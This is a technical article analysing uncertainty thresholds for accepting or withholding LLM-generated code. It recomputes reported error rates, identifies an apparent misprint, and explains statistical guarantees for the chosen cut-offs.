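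| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4/6 = 67% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 1.05 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4/6 = 67% |
| 1.61 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3/6 = 50% |

Thresholds of 0 and 0.67 tie on accuracy. At 0 the policy withholds one correct program and accepts no wrong ones, while at 0.67 it accepts one wrong program and withholds no correct ones. Accuracy weights these two errors equally, but an operator who runs the code without review would much prefer the threshold of 0. The tie rule selects 0 here.

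On half B, a threshold of 0 accepts one correct program and one wrong one, and withholds two correct ones, so its accuracy is 50%. The accepted wrong program scored 0 because all five samples shared its mistake. With the halves swapped, the search on half B selects a threshold of 0.95, which is 83% accurate on both halves. On half A, it accepts one wrong program.

Over both halves, the accuracy is 8/12, or 67%, compared with 83% on the data used to choose the thresholds. There are two false positives and two false negatives, each 16.7% of the 12 decisions. The three percentages add up to 100% because every decision is either correct or one of these two kinds of mistake.

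### The reported results

| Score | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, length-corrected probabilities | 81.2% | 0.01% | 17.5% | 98.7% |
| Entropy, equal weights | 77.8% | 0.01% | 20.3% | 98.1% |
| Probability of the top-ranked program | 36.5% | 26.8% | 37.3% | 100.6% |

Sharma and David conclude that their policy is cautious about accepting code, which they consider valuable because wrong code can be dangerous. But the search weighted false positives and false negatives equally, so the policy's caution must come from how the scores were distributed. Raising the threshold further would have accepted more wrong programs than correct ones, at least on the half of the data used to choose it. With another model, the same search could choose a threshold that accepts many wrong programs.

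Weighting by token probabilities gave fewer mistakes of both kinds than equal weighting. Changing the threshold on the same ranking could only have reduced one kind of mistake by increasing the other, so the probabilities seem to have improved the ranking itself. The improvement is small, though, and may depend on which programs the researchers happened to discard.

### Why 0.01% is probably a misprinted fraction

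The test involved at most 831 programs, so it cannot produce a rate of 0.01%. A single accepted wrong program would make the rate at least 0.12%, and with none the table would show 0%.

The sample became even smaller after the researchers discarded wrong programs. The model passed about 29% of the tests on average across the three difficulty levels, so no more than 32.5% of its programs could have passed over 90% of their tests. If that average describes the top-ranked programs, at most about 270 of them counted as correct, and a sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong programs had at most about 540. One error in 540 is 0.19%. Even if the researchers had counted all five samples for every problem, one error among 4,155 programs would be 0.024%.

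If the false positives make up the rest of each row, they were 1.3% with length-corrected probabilities and 1.9% with equal weights. As fractions, these are 0.013 and 0.019, which both become 0.01 when cut off after two decimal places. The error may have arisen when someone then added a percentage sign, turning 0.01 into 0.01%.

The table in an earlier version of the paper has different figures, so it provides a second test of this explanation. It lists accuracies of 78.1%, 75.2% and 33.5%, false positives of 0.02%, 0.02% and 28.4%, and false negatives of 19.7%, 22.2% and 38.1%.

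| Version and weighting | False positives as printed | Remainder after accuracy and false negatives | Remainder as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, length-corrected | 0.02% | 2.2% | 0.022 |
| Earlier, equal weights | 0.02% | 2.6% | 0.026 |
| Later, length-corrected | 0.01% | 1.3% | 0.013 |
| Later, equal weights | 0.01% | 1.9% | 0.019 |

Truncating the fractions to two decimals gives the printed number in all four cases. Rounding gives it in only two, since 0.026 would become 0.03 and 0.019 would become 0.02. The paper's introduction gives the false positive rate as 0.02%, apparently because the researchers updated the earlier table but not the introduction. They replaced every number in the table but kept the percentage signs, so the later version does not correct the problem.

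*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes general methods for checks like this, covering 20 common measures, including accuracy. The tests can show conclusively that a set of figures is inconsistent, but not whether the figures or the assumed set-up are wrong. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes software that runs such tests and treats a number truncated after k decimals as accurate to within 10⁻ᵏ. With that tolerance, a fraction of 0.01 stands for anything from 0 to 2%, and 0.02 for anything from 1% to 3%. All four remainders fall within these ranges, but none of them fits if the printed figures are percentages.

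The two error columns cannot be rates with separate denominators, as the FPR and the false negative rate are. If they were, the policy in the first row would misjudge at most 17.5% of either the correct or the wrong programs, and its accuracy would be at least 82.5% whatever the mix of the two, but the reported accuracy is 81.2%.

The missing 1.3% and 1.9% might also be tasks that the system could not score, although the 1.9% gap is in the row for equal weights, where scoring should fail less often because it needs no token probabilities.

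The baseline row adds up to 100.6% in the later version and exactly 100% in the earlier one. Rounding three figures can account for only 0.15 points of the excess, so the later table contains at least one other error, and the remainders of 1.3% and 1.9% may be somewhat off too. The explanation that the false positives are misprinted fractions is an inference from the printed numbers, and only the original counts could confirm it.

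### What the corrected figures imply

The table converts the corrected share into the rates that matter to an operator, assuming that half of the balanced sample was correct. The last row covers the original programs and assumes that 32.5% of them were correct, which is the upper limit.

| | 0.01% taken literally | Corrected, length-corrected probabilities | Corrected, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
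| Correct programs accepted (TPR) | 65% | 65% | 59% |
| Wrong programs accepted (FPR) | 0.02% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Error rate among accepted, balanced sample | 0.03% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Error rate among accepted, original programs | 0.06% | 7.7% | 11.7% |

With the better of the two scores, about one in 13 accepted programs would therefore be wrong, or more if the model solved fewer than 32.5% of the tasks. If 0.01% were right, it would be about one in 1,600.

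The balanced sample may not have been exactly half correct programs. If the baseline was tested on the same sample, with 37.3% of programs being false negatives and 26.8% false positives, then between 37.3% and 73.2% of the programs were correct. Over this range, the length-corrected score's FPR would be between 2.1% and 4.9%.

Even the corrected FPR of 2.6% is low compared with other evidence. Under the bell-curve assumption, accepting 65% of the correct programs and only 2.6% of the wrong ones requires an AUROC of about 0.95, while the best uncertainty scores have reached 0.84 to 0.87 on LiveCodeBench. He and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.844 for DSDE on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and at that level a threshold that accepts 65% of the correct programs would also accept about 15% of the wrong ones. The low FPR could still be right, because real scores need not follow bell curves and a weak model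 on hard problems may rarely make the same mistake five times.

Models repeat their mistakes much more often on easier problems. In about a third of the faulty tasks that Valentin and colleagues examined, all the samples agreed.

The later version of Sharma and David's paper also reports much stronger correlations between uncertainty and correctness. On easy problems, the correlation is −0.56 with length-corrected probabilities and −0.51 with equal weights, compared with −0.25 and −0.23 in the earlier version. The paper's description of these correlations changed from weak to strong, but accuracy in the threshold test rose by only about three points. Both versions describe that test in the same words, so it is unclear what changed.

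### A baseline worse than withholding everything

The baseline's accuracy of 36.5% is lower than a policy can get without using any score. Accepting every program gives an accuracy equal to the share of programs that are correct, and withholding every program gives an accuracy equal to the share that are wrong, so one of the two always reaches at least 50%. If half the sample was correct, the baseline accepted about 54% of the wrong programs but only 25% of the correct ones.

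Token probabilities are a weak uncertainty score, but they have performed better elsewhere. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* tested 17 uncertainty scores, several of them based on token probabilities, on four open models and two sets of short Python problems. The best score for each pairing of model and problem set had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70. If such scores followed bell curves of equal width for correct and incorrect code, their best accuracy on a balanced sample would be about 57% to 64%.

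Cross-validation can push the accuracy of a useless score slightly below 50%. If half A happens to contain more wrong programs than correct ones, the threshold search on A will tend to withhold everything. Half B then has more correct programs than wrong ones, so withholding everything does worse there. With 540 programs, this effect would usually lower accuracy by only a point or two. It could explain a gap of 13.5 points only if the sample was very small.

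The comparison may also have been reversed, since a probability needs the opposite rule from an entropy, and Sharma and David contradict themselves about whether they accepted high or low scores. They must have accepted low entropies, because accepting high ones could hardly have given 81.2%.

They may have chosen the baseline's threshold with one rule and applied it with the other. Reversing every decision would turn 36.5% into 63.5%, which is near the top of the range for a working token-probability score. But the baseline's correlations with correctness were only 0.09 to 0.17 for this model, so 63.5% would be surprisingly good. We can't determine the cause from the table.

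Sharma and David present the gap between 81.2% and 36.5% as a significant improvement over token probabilities. A safer baseline for their policy is the 50% that withholding everything would score on a balanced sample, which reduces the gain from 45 points to 31.

### Programs that fail up to a tenth of their tests

Counting a program as correct when it passes more than 90% of its tests makes the false positive share look lower than it would under the usual definition, which requires passing all of them. The size of the effect depends on the number of tests. With ten or fewer, a program still has to pass every test, because nine out of ten is not more than 90%, but with 40 it can fail three and still count as correct.

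When an otherwise good program fails a test, the test often uses an unusual input, such as an empty list or a negative number. A slow algorithm may run out of time only on the largest inputs. A programming contest would reject either kind of program, and in real software, such inputs can cause failures long after a developer has accepted the code.

A near-miss is also likely to get a low uncertainty score, because all five samples may fail to handle the same unusual case, or the symbolic execution may run out of time before it finds a difference between them.

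Under the 90% label, accepting such a program counts as a success. If the balanced sample had 540 programs, the policy would have accepted about 175 labelled correct and 7 labelled wrong. If 5% of those 175 failed at least one test, the number of false positives would rise by about 9, from 1.3% to 2.9% of the sample.

Sharma, David, He and colleagues later labeled a program correct only if it passed every test. Their policy for GPT-4o-mini accepted 6% to 7% of the wrong programs. They also used a different model and score, so the change in label may explain only part of the increase.

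### What the result still supports

The corrected result is still much better than having no filter. On the original programs, 32.5% of which were correct, the better threshold would lead to the right decision about 87% of the time, compared with 67.5% for withholding everything. It would also let through nearly two thirds of the correct programs. The gain probably doesn't come only from separating easy problems from hard ones, since the correlation between uncertainty and correctness was around −0.5 within each difficulty level.

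The misprint matters most when mistakes do serious harm. On the original programs, the policy accepts about 12 correct programs for each wrong one, so it is better than withholding everything only if accepting a wrong program is less than 12 times as harmful as withholding a correct one. If the false positive share were 0.01%, that limit would be about 1,600 times. A company could reasonably use this policy to decide which programs an engineer reviews first, but the result does not justify running accepted programs on a production database without review.

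Equal weights lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points (2.9 in the earlier version), which adds to the evidence that an operator can do without token probabilities.

Sharma and David do not report the threshold's value, so anyone who wants to reuse it will have to run the search again. The value would suit only their formula with five samples and this model.

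## Experiments that limit the errors accepted

Searching for maximum accuracy does not limit how many wrong programs the policy accepts. Two experiments set such a limit first. He et al. capped the false positive rate and then maximised accuracy within the cap. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) sampled 100 programs per task and looked for the level of agreement at which almost none of the accepted programs were wrong. The two experiments' error rates, 6.4% and 2%, have different denominators, so they cannot be compared directly.

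### A cap on the false positive rate

He and colleagues tested the cap on GPT-4o-mini's programs for LiveCodeBench, counting a program as correct only if it passed every test. For both SDE and DSDE, they used five-fold cross-validation, and in each round chose the most accurate threshold that met the cap on the four training folds.

| Score | Cap on the FPR | FPR on held-out folds | Accuracy on held-out folds |
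|---|---|---|---|
| SDE | 5% | 6.4% ± 2.8 | 74.5% ± 9.5 |
| DSDE | 5% | 6.4% ± 2.8 | 74.5% ± 9.5 |
| SDE | 20% | 6.9% ± 2.8 | 73.4% ± 8.8 |
| DSDE | 20% | 6.8% ± 2.8 | 75.0% ± 9.5 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over the five folds, in percentage points. Because GPT-4o-mini's pass@1 was 49.24%, the results under the 5% cap imply that the policy accepted roughly 285 correct programs and 34 wrong ones. Its coverage was therefore about 30%, and about 11% of the programs it accepted were wrong.

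### Why the held-out rate exceeded the cap

Any threshold search favours thresholds that did well partly by luck, so one that only just meets the cap on the training folds can exceed it on new tasks. Even a threshold with a true FPR of exactly 5% would exceed the cap on about half of new samples. In a test fold with about 107 wrong programs, accepting five gives an FPR of 4.7% and accepting seven gives 6.5%.

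The identical results for SDE and DSDE suggest another reason. The two scores usually rank tasks differently, but both are zero when all ten sampled programs behave alike. Unless someone copied a row by mistake, the threshold was probably zero in every round, and the policy accepted a program only when all ten behaved alike. If so, neither score could have reached an FPR of 1% here without withholding every program.

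A threshold of zero should also have exceeded the cap during training. Over the five rounds, each program is in the training folds four times and in the test fold once, so a fixed threshold has about the same average FPR on both. The search may have fallen back on zero when no threshold met the cap. Or some folds may have had far more wrong programs than others, so that the average of the five rates differed from the overall rate. The spread in accuracy supports the second explanation, because accuracy varied by 9.5 points across folds, while random folds of 211 tasks would vary by about 3.

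### Why a looser cap changed little

Under the 20% cap, the most accurate threshold accepted only about 7% of the wrong programs, so removing the cap would probably have given the same result. SDE's accuracy fell by 1.1 points when the cap was loosened from 5% to 20%. Loosening the cap cannot lower accuracy on the training folds, because every threshold that meets a 5% cap also meets a 20% cap, so the drop is probably noise.

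An operator who can tolerate an FPR of 20% and wants more programs should use the Neyman–Pearson rule, which accepts as many correct programs as that cap allows. If DSDE's scores followed bell curves consistent with its AUROC of 0.844, this rule would accept about 72% of the correct programs and raise coverage from 30% to about 46%. Accuracy would be about 76%, close to the 75% that He and colleagues measured, so an operator who wants only to maximise accuracy would have little reason to raise the FPR to 20%.

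### Functional clustering

Ravuri and Amarasinghe's system handles each task in five steps:

1. Ask language models for n programs.
2. Ask a language model for m test inputs, without the expected outputs.
3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox.
4. Put programs in the same cluster if all their outputs match.
5. If the largest cluster contains at least a share τ of the programs, return any program from it. Otherwise abstain.

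The share is a confidence score, so the system accepts programs with high values and withholds those with low values. On LiveCodeBench, 50 programs came from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. The HumanEval results use only the 50 programs from GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the test inputs for both benchmarks.

Part of the benefit comes from returning a program from the largest cluster instead of the first one generated. Before the system withheld anything, a program from the largest cluster was correct on 50.9% of 212 LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 35.1% for a randomly chosen program.

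### What the binomial bound covers

Let C be the probability that a newly sampled program belongs to a particular cluster. The number of the n samples that fall in it then follows a binomial distribution. If C is below τ, the probability that the cluster still reaches the cut-off is:

P(observed share ≥ τ) = Σ (n choose k) × Cᵏ × (1 − C)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from nτ (rounded up) to n

This is at most exp[−n × D], where:

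D = τ × ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) × ln[(1 − τ)/(1 − C)]

The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. In Ravuri and Amarasinghe's example, 100 samples and a gap of 0.2 between τ and C give a bound of about one in a million, which holds for a cut-off near 0.3. At 0.57, the strictest cut-off they use on LiveCodeBench, the same gap and number of samples give a bound of about one in 3,700.

This formula does not include correctness. The bound limits the chance that a small cluster looks large, but a large cluster can still be wrong. Suppose 70% of the programs a model writes for some task share a misreading of the prompt. With 100 samples and a cut-off of 0.57, the system would accept one of these wrong programs more than 99% of the time, and drawing more samples would raise that rate further.

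Ravuri and Amarasinghe assume that mistakes are essentially random and that incorrect programs scatter over many small clusters, while correct programs fall into one. This is plausible when the mistake is a mistyped operator, but much less plausible when it is a misread prompt.

The test inputs can also miss a difference between programs. If two programs differ on a fraction δ of inputs, m random inputs all miss the difference with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. With 300 inputs, this probability is 5% when δ is 1% and 74% when δ is 0.1%. But a model writes the inputs, so they are not random. Bouchard and colleagues warn that generated tests may correlate with the model's own solutions, so the inputs may leave out the same unusual case that the programs fail to handle.

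### What the 2% is a share of

Ravuri and Amarasinghe report that their method cuts the error rate of returned answers on LiveCodeBench from about 65% to 2%, or to zero with a stricter cut-off. The cut-offs appear in the master's thesis that the paper is based on, Ravuri (2025), *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*. The numbers of accepted programs below are calculated from the reported percentages of the 212 tasks.

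| Stated error limit | Cut-off (share of programs) | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 33 (15.6% of tasks) | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.45 | 54 (25.5%) | 2 | 3.6% |
| 2% | 0.34 | 78 (36.8%) | 4 | 4.9% |

The stated limits must be shares of all tasks, not of accepted programs. At the 1% cut-off the system accepts 54 correct programs, so a single wrong one would make up 1.8% of those accepted. A 1% limit on accepted programs would therefore allow no wrong programs, the same as the 0% limit, but the 1% cut-off accepts 21 more correct programs than the 0% cut-off. As a share of all 212 tasks, 1% allows two wrong programs and 2% allows four.

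This kind of limit is easier to meet when the policy accepts fewer programs. A system that answered only 10% of tasks could be wrong on a fifth of its answers and still have an error rate of 2% by this measure. Among accepted programs, the error rate on LiveCodeBench still falls sharply, from about 65% to about 5%.

The 212 tasks also leave out seven that allow several valid outputs, which exact matching cannot handle. With those included, the 2% cut-off gives a correct answer on 31.1% of the 219 tasks.

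On HumanEval, the 2% cut-off accepted correct programs for 85.2% of tasks and wrong ones for four tasks, so about 2.8% of the accepted programs were wrong. The HumanEval cut-offs were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.84, all higher than the strictest one on LiveCodeBench. The cut-off that gave no errors on LiveCodeBench would let through more errors on HumanEval than the 2% limit allows, although Ravuri and Amarasinghe call their threshold universal.

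The mix of models probably explains some of this difference. On LiveCodeBench, two models each supplied half of the 100 programs, so a cluster of 57 must include at least seven from each. The zero-error cut-off therefore requires some agreement between the models, while on HumanEval GPT-4o can reach any cut-off alone.

### Zero errors in 33 programs

Finding no errors in 33 accepted programs is weak evidence that the true error rate is close to zero. If the true rate were 8.7%, a sample of 33 would still contain no errors 5% of the time, so the data are compatible with a rate that high at 95% confidence.

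Even that calculation is too favourable, because it assumes that the researchers fixed the cut-off before seeing the results. They instead placed it just above the wrong program with the largest cluster, which guarantees zero errors on these tasks. Any score, even a useless one, has a cut-off with no observed errors, but with a useless score, typically only one or two correct programs would rank above the first wrong one. Here 33 did, which shows that agreement is informative.

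The largest cluster was wrong on 104 of the 212 tasks. If new tasks are like these, a new wrong program has about a 1 in 105 chance of ranking above all 104 wrong ones. As a rough estimate, the FPR on new tasks would then be 1%, and 3% of accepted programs would be wrong.

An experiment would need 299 accepted programs, all correct, at a cut-off fixed in advance to show with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted programs is below 1%. If 15.6% of tasks are accepted, that would take about 1,900 labelled tasks. Zhou and colleagues use the same cluster share as one of their scores, but they calibrate the cut-off to a stated risk limit.

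### Which mistakes got through

Ravuri and Amarasinghe read the programs for every LiveCodeBench task on which the largest cluster was wrong and sorted the failures into six categories. The number of failures in each category is inferred from how many of the 219 tasks remained after they removed that category.

| Category | Tasks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit exceeded | 52 | The method is valid but too slow |
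| Wrong algorithm | 17 | The chosen method cannot solve the problem |
| Missing constraint | 14 | The program ignores a detail in the prompt |
| Incomplete response | 12 | For example, the program never prints its answer |
| One-line mistake | 10 | For example, < in place of ≤ |
| Out of scope | 7 | The task allows several valid outputs |

At the 2% cut-off, three of the four accepted wrong programs had missed a constraint and one used a wrong algorithm. All the incomplete responses and one-line mistakes were rejected, as the researchers' theory predicts. However, their claim that every remaining failure comes from a misunderstood specification is too strong, since a model can understand a problem and still choose an algorithm that does not solve it.

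A few confident mistakes greatly reduce coverage. The zero-error cut-off accepts 33 correct programs when all tasks are included, 54 when the 14 missing-constraint tasks are removed, and 78 when the wrong-algorithm tasks are removed too. An operator can't remove these tasks in practice, because identifying them requires knowing which answers are wrong.

In all 52 tasks with slow programs, the largest cluster was smaller than in any correctly solved task. This is surprising, because slow programs that use a valid method should agree on small inputs. Perhaps many of these programs also ran out of time in the sandbox, which would have broken up their clusters.

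### Four rewritten prompts

The researchers traced all four confident mistakes on HumanEval to misunderstood prompts. They added a clarification to each prompt, and the model then solved all four tasks with high confidence. One task is to check whether the length of the overlap between two intervals is a prime number, and the clarification defines the length of an interval from a to b as b − a. Another is to evaluate an arithmetic expression, and the clarification is an instruction to respect the order of operations.

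The original prompts were less ambiguous than this suggests. Each included at least one example that ruled out the misreading that the clarification was meant to prevent. The arithmetic prompt gives the value of 2 + 3 × 4 − 5 as 9, whereas working from left to right gives 15. If the programs made the mistakes that the clarifications address, running them on the prompts' examples would have exposed the mistakes in all four. An operator could add this check without labelled data.

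Ravuri also describes an early prototype that asks the user a clarifying question when the largest cluster is too small. It reduced abstentions on HumanEval by about a third without adding errors. It would not have caught these four mistakes, though, because the programs agreed and so would not have triggered a question.

### Confident shared errors

The glass-and-mug task from He and colleagues shows how such an error can be accepted. Eight of the ten programs wrongly emptied the glass whenever the mug was empty, so functional clustering would have returned one of them even at the zero-error cut-off for LiveCodeBench. The same share of programs agreed in the digit task, where the cluster of eight was correct, so the two tasks cannot be distinguished by that share.

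Models vary widely in how often they repeat their mistakes. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on incoherence, lists results for 16 models. Below is the share of tasks with errors where ten sampled programs never disagreed.

| Model | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 8% |
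| GPT-4o | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 52% | 70% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60% | 72% |

A policy that accepts whenever all ten programs agree would accept a wrong program on each of these tasks. Small models make more mistakes, but their mistakes are easier to detect. Capability doesn't fully explain this, since DeepSeek-Coder R1 had a lower average error than Claude 4 Opus on MBPP, but its programs still disagreed with each other more often.

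A similar pattern appears in question answering as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all agree with it. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. If code follows the same pattern, any test based on agreement between samples will miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

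A second model can help here, as it did in the ensemble experiments on code. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activations as it processed the first model's answer. Combining this with a similar classifier on the first model raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. They did not test this method on code, but Ravuri reports that sampling programs from two models instead of one halved the remaining errors at the same coverage.

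### Results by model

Ravuri and Amarasinghe also ran functional clustering separately on five models. For each model, they chose the cut-off at which the share of tasks with an accepted correct program equalled the model's average accuracy without the filter. They report wrong programs as a share of all tasks, and the last column converts this to a share of accepted programs.

| Model | Correct accepted (share of all tasks) | Wrong accepted (share of all tasks) | Error rate among accepted |
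|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.0% | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.7% | 12.3% | 36.2% |

The researchers call GPT-4o the clear winner because its error rate is less than half that of any GPT-4.1 model. Among accepted programs, however, its advantage over GPT-4.1 falls to 2.5 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 answers nearly twice as many tasks. The models may also have been tested on different sets of tasks, because GPT-4.1's error rate of 9.52% is impossible on 219 tasks, where 20 errors would give 9.13% and 21 would give 9.59%.

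Every model does much worse here than the mixed pool did at its 2% cut-off. GPT-4o alone correctly answered 36.9% of tasks with an error rate of 10%, while the mixed pool correctly answered 36.8% with an error rate of 4.9%. Adding Claude 3 Haiku's programs seems to have helped, although it is a much weaker model. The mixed pool's figures leave out the seven out-of-scope tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

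### What the samples cost

Functional clustering needs n + m model calls and n × m program runs for each task, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe expect the model calls to take up most of the running time. Because the system withholds most of what it generates, it uses much more computation per accepted program than per task. It generates about 260 programs for each one accepted at the 2% cut-off and about 640 at the zero-error cut-off, compared with about 33 for the policy of He and colleagues.

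Valentin and colleagues paid $8.81 for GPT-4o to write ten programs for each of 426 MBPP tasks, or about 2 cents per task. At that rate, 100 programs would cost about 21 cents per task, and each program accepted at the zero-error cut-off would cost about $1.30. Using GPT-4o for every LiveCodeBench program would probably cost more, because that benchmark needs longer programs.

Extra samples add little if the operator only wants to rank tasks. Bouchard and colleagues found that five samples gave an AUROC within 0.01 to 0.02 of that from ten in most settings, and He and colleagues found no measurable gain beyond ten. Extra samples help when the cut-off is strict. If 95% of a model's programs for a task behave alike, ten samples will all agree 60% of the time, but 100 samples will almost never all agree. With 100 samples, an operator can therefore abstain on such a task and still accept one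 where the model's programs always behave alike.

### The two designs compared

The base rates are almost the same. GPT-4o-mini's first program was correct on 49% of tasks, and the program from Ravuri and Amarasinghe's largest cluster was correct on 51%.

| | He and colleagues, 5% cap | Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2% cut-off | Ravuri and Amarasinghe, zero-error cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate they limited | FPR | Wrong accepted ÷ all tasks | Wrong accepted ÷ all tasks |
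| Tasks | 1,055 | 212 | 212 |
| Programs sampled per task | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Coverage | about 30% | 38.7% | 15.6% |
| Correct programs accepted | about 55% | 72% | 31% |
| FPR | 6.4% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Wrong accepted ÷ all tasks | about 3.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Error rate among accepted | about 11% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Tasks used to measure errors | Held out | Same as for the cut-off | Same as for the cut-off |

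Functional clustering looks better on every rate at the 2% cut-off, but the evidence for it is weaker. Four errors in 82 accepted programs are compatible with a true error rate from 1.3% to 12%, a range that includes He and colleagues' figure of about 11%. Choosing the cut-off on the same tasks also makes the result look better than it is. Some of the advantage may still be real, since functional clustering used ten times as many samples, a second model and the most common behaviour instead of the first program.

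Neither design limits the error rate among accepted programs. On tasks where only 20% of programs are correct, about 32% of the programs accepted by He and colleagues' policy would be wrong if its FPR stayed at 6.4% and it accepted the same share of correct programs.

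## Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A threshold can keep an error rate within its limit on the calibration tasks but exceed that limit on new ones, as happened with He and colleagues' 5% cap. Statistical guarantees allow for this with a safety margin that shrinks as the calibration data grow. Each guarantee specifies a limit on an error rate, α, and the highest acceptable probability, δ, that calibration returns a threshold whose true error rate is above α. With α at 1% and δ at 5%, at most one calibration in 20 would return a threshold whose true error rate is above 1%.

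### One fixed cut-off

Suppose a developer fixes the cut-off before seeing the calibration data. Each wrong program then gets past it with the same probability, the FPR, and the number that get past follows a binomial distribution. If the FPR is R, the probability that none of n wrong programs gets past is (1 − R)ⁿ. A clean result rules out, with 95% confidence, every R for which this probability is below 5%. The upper bound on the FPR is therefore:

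R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| FPR to rule out | Wrong programs needed, with none accepted | Tasks needed if 50% of programs are correct | Tasks needed if 95% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 | about 600 | about 6,000 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 6,000 | about 60,000 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 | about 60,000 | about 600,000 |

A low FPR is harder to certify for better models, because they produce fewer wrong programs to test the policy on. Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 182 of the 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks. Even if a policy withheld all 182 wrong programs, the 95% upper bound on its FPR would be 1.6%, so the whole benchmark is too small to certify an FPR of 1% for that model.

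The sample sizes in the table are minimums because they are enough only if the policy accepts none of the wrong programs in the sample. A policy with a true FPR of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of withholding all 299 wrong programs. Certifying the 1% limit takes 473 wrong programs if the policy accepts one of them, and 628 if it accepts two.

A method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 gives the exact bound for any number of errors. The bound is the largest R at which the probability of accepting k or fewer of n wrong programs is still 5%. The example policy that accepted 35 of 700 wrong programs has a measured FPR of 5% and an upper bound of about 6.6%. To certify a 5% cap, the developer would have to lower the threshold until the policy accepted at most 25 of the 700.

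The same formula works for the error rate among accepted programs, with n as the number of accepted programs. Certifying this rate takes far fewer tasks when the model is good. If 95% of programs are correct, a few hundred tasks can yield 299 accepted programs, while collecting 299 wrong ones takes about 6,000 tasks.

The calculation assumes that the programs are independent. If 300 accepted programs come from 30 projects, and the programs within each project are either all correct or all wrong, the sample is only as informative as 30 independent programs. If none of the programs has an error, the bound is then 9.5% rather than 1%.

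Some papers use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler and also gives a valid bound, but it needs far more data when errors are rare. Certifying an error rate of 1% with no observed errors takes 14,979 programs, compared with 299 for the exact bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) compares the two bounds on question answering. With a 5% limit on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Hoeffding's bound gave no usable threshold in any of 100 data splits for six of the seven models. The exact bound gave one in every split for four of the seven.

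### Why searching for a cut-off needs a correction

If a developer tests 20 cut-offs that all break the limit, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. Real cut-offs share most of their accepted programs, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of cut-offs, K. With 20 cut-offs and δ at 5%, each one has to pass at 0.25%, so the chance that any bad one passes is at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. The amount of data needed grows slowly with K. Certifying a 1% error rate with no observed errors requires 299 accepted programs for one cut-off, 597 for 20 cut-offs and 986 for 1,000.

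In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the number of tests with a binary search, which tests the middle cut-off, then a more lenient one if it passes or a stricter one if it fails. With 1,000 calibration tasks the search makes ten tests, so it divides δ by ten and the minimum falls to 528 accepted programs. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* uses this search for code. The paper's proof has a weak point, because it assumes that the labels don't affect which ten cut-offs the search tests, when they do. A cautious developer could divide δ by the number of cut-offs the search might have tested, which brings the minimum back to about 986.

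The FPR needs no correction, because raising the threshold can only let more wrong programs through. A search can return a bad threshold only if it passes the point where the FPR first exceeds the limit, and the chance of that mistake is at most δ. Ravuri and Amarasinghe's zero-error cut-off therefore supports a bound on the FPR, even though they chose it after seeing the results. With 104 wrong programs and none accepted, the FPR is below 2.8% with 95% confidence, if new tasks are like theirs.

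Loosening the threshold can lower the error rate among accepted programs as well as raise it, since the programs it adds may be correct. Learn then Test, a framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues, still works in this case. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the developer lists candidate settings and, for each, tests the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the limit. A setting passes if this hypothesis is rejected. A correction such as Bonferroni ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes meets the limit. The developer can then pick the passing setting that accepts the most programs. A setting can also combine several thresholds.

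Fixed-sequence testing is often more efficient. The developer tests the cut-offs in an order chosen in advance, usually from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ, because the search can return a bad cut-off only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches.

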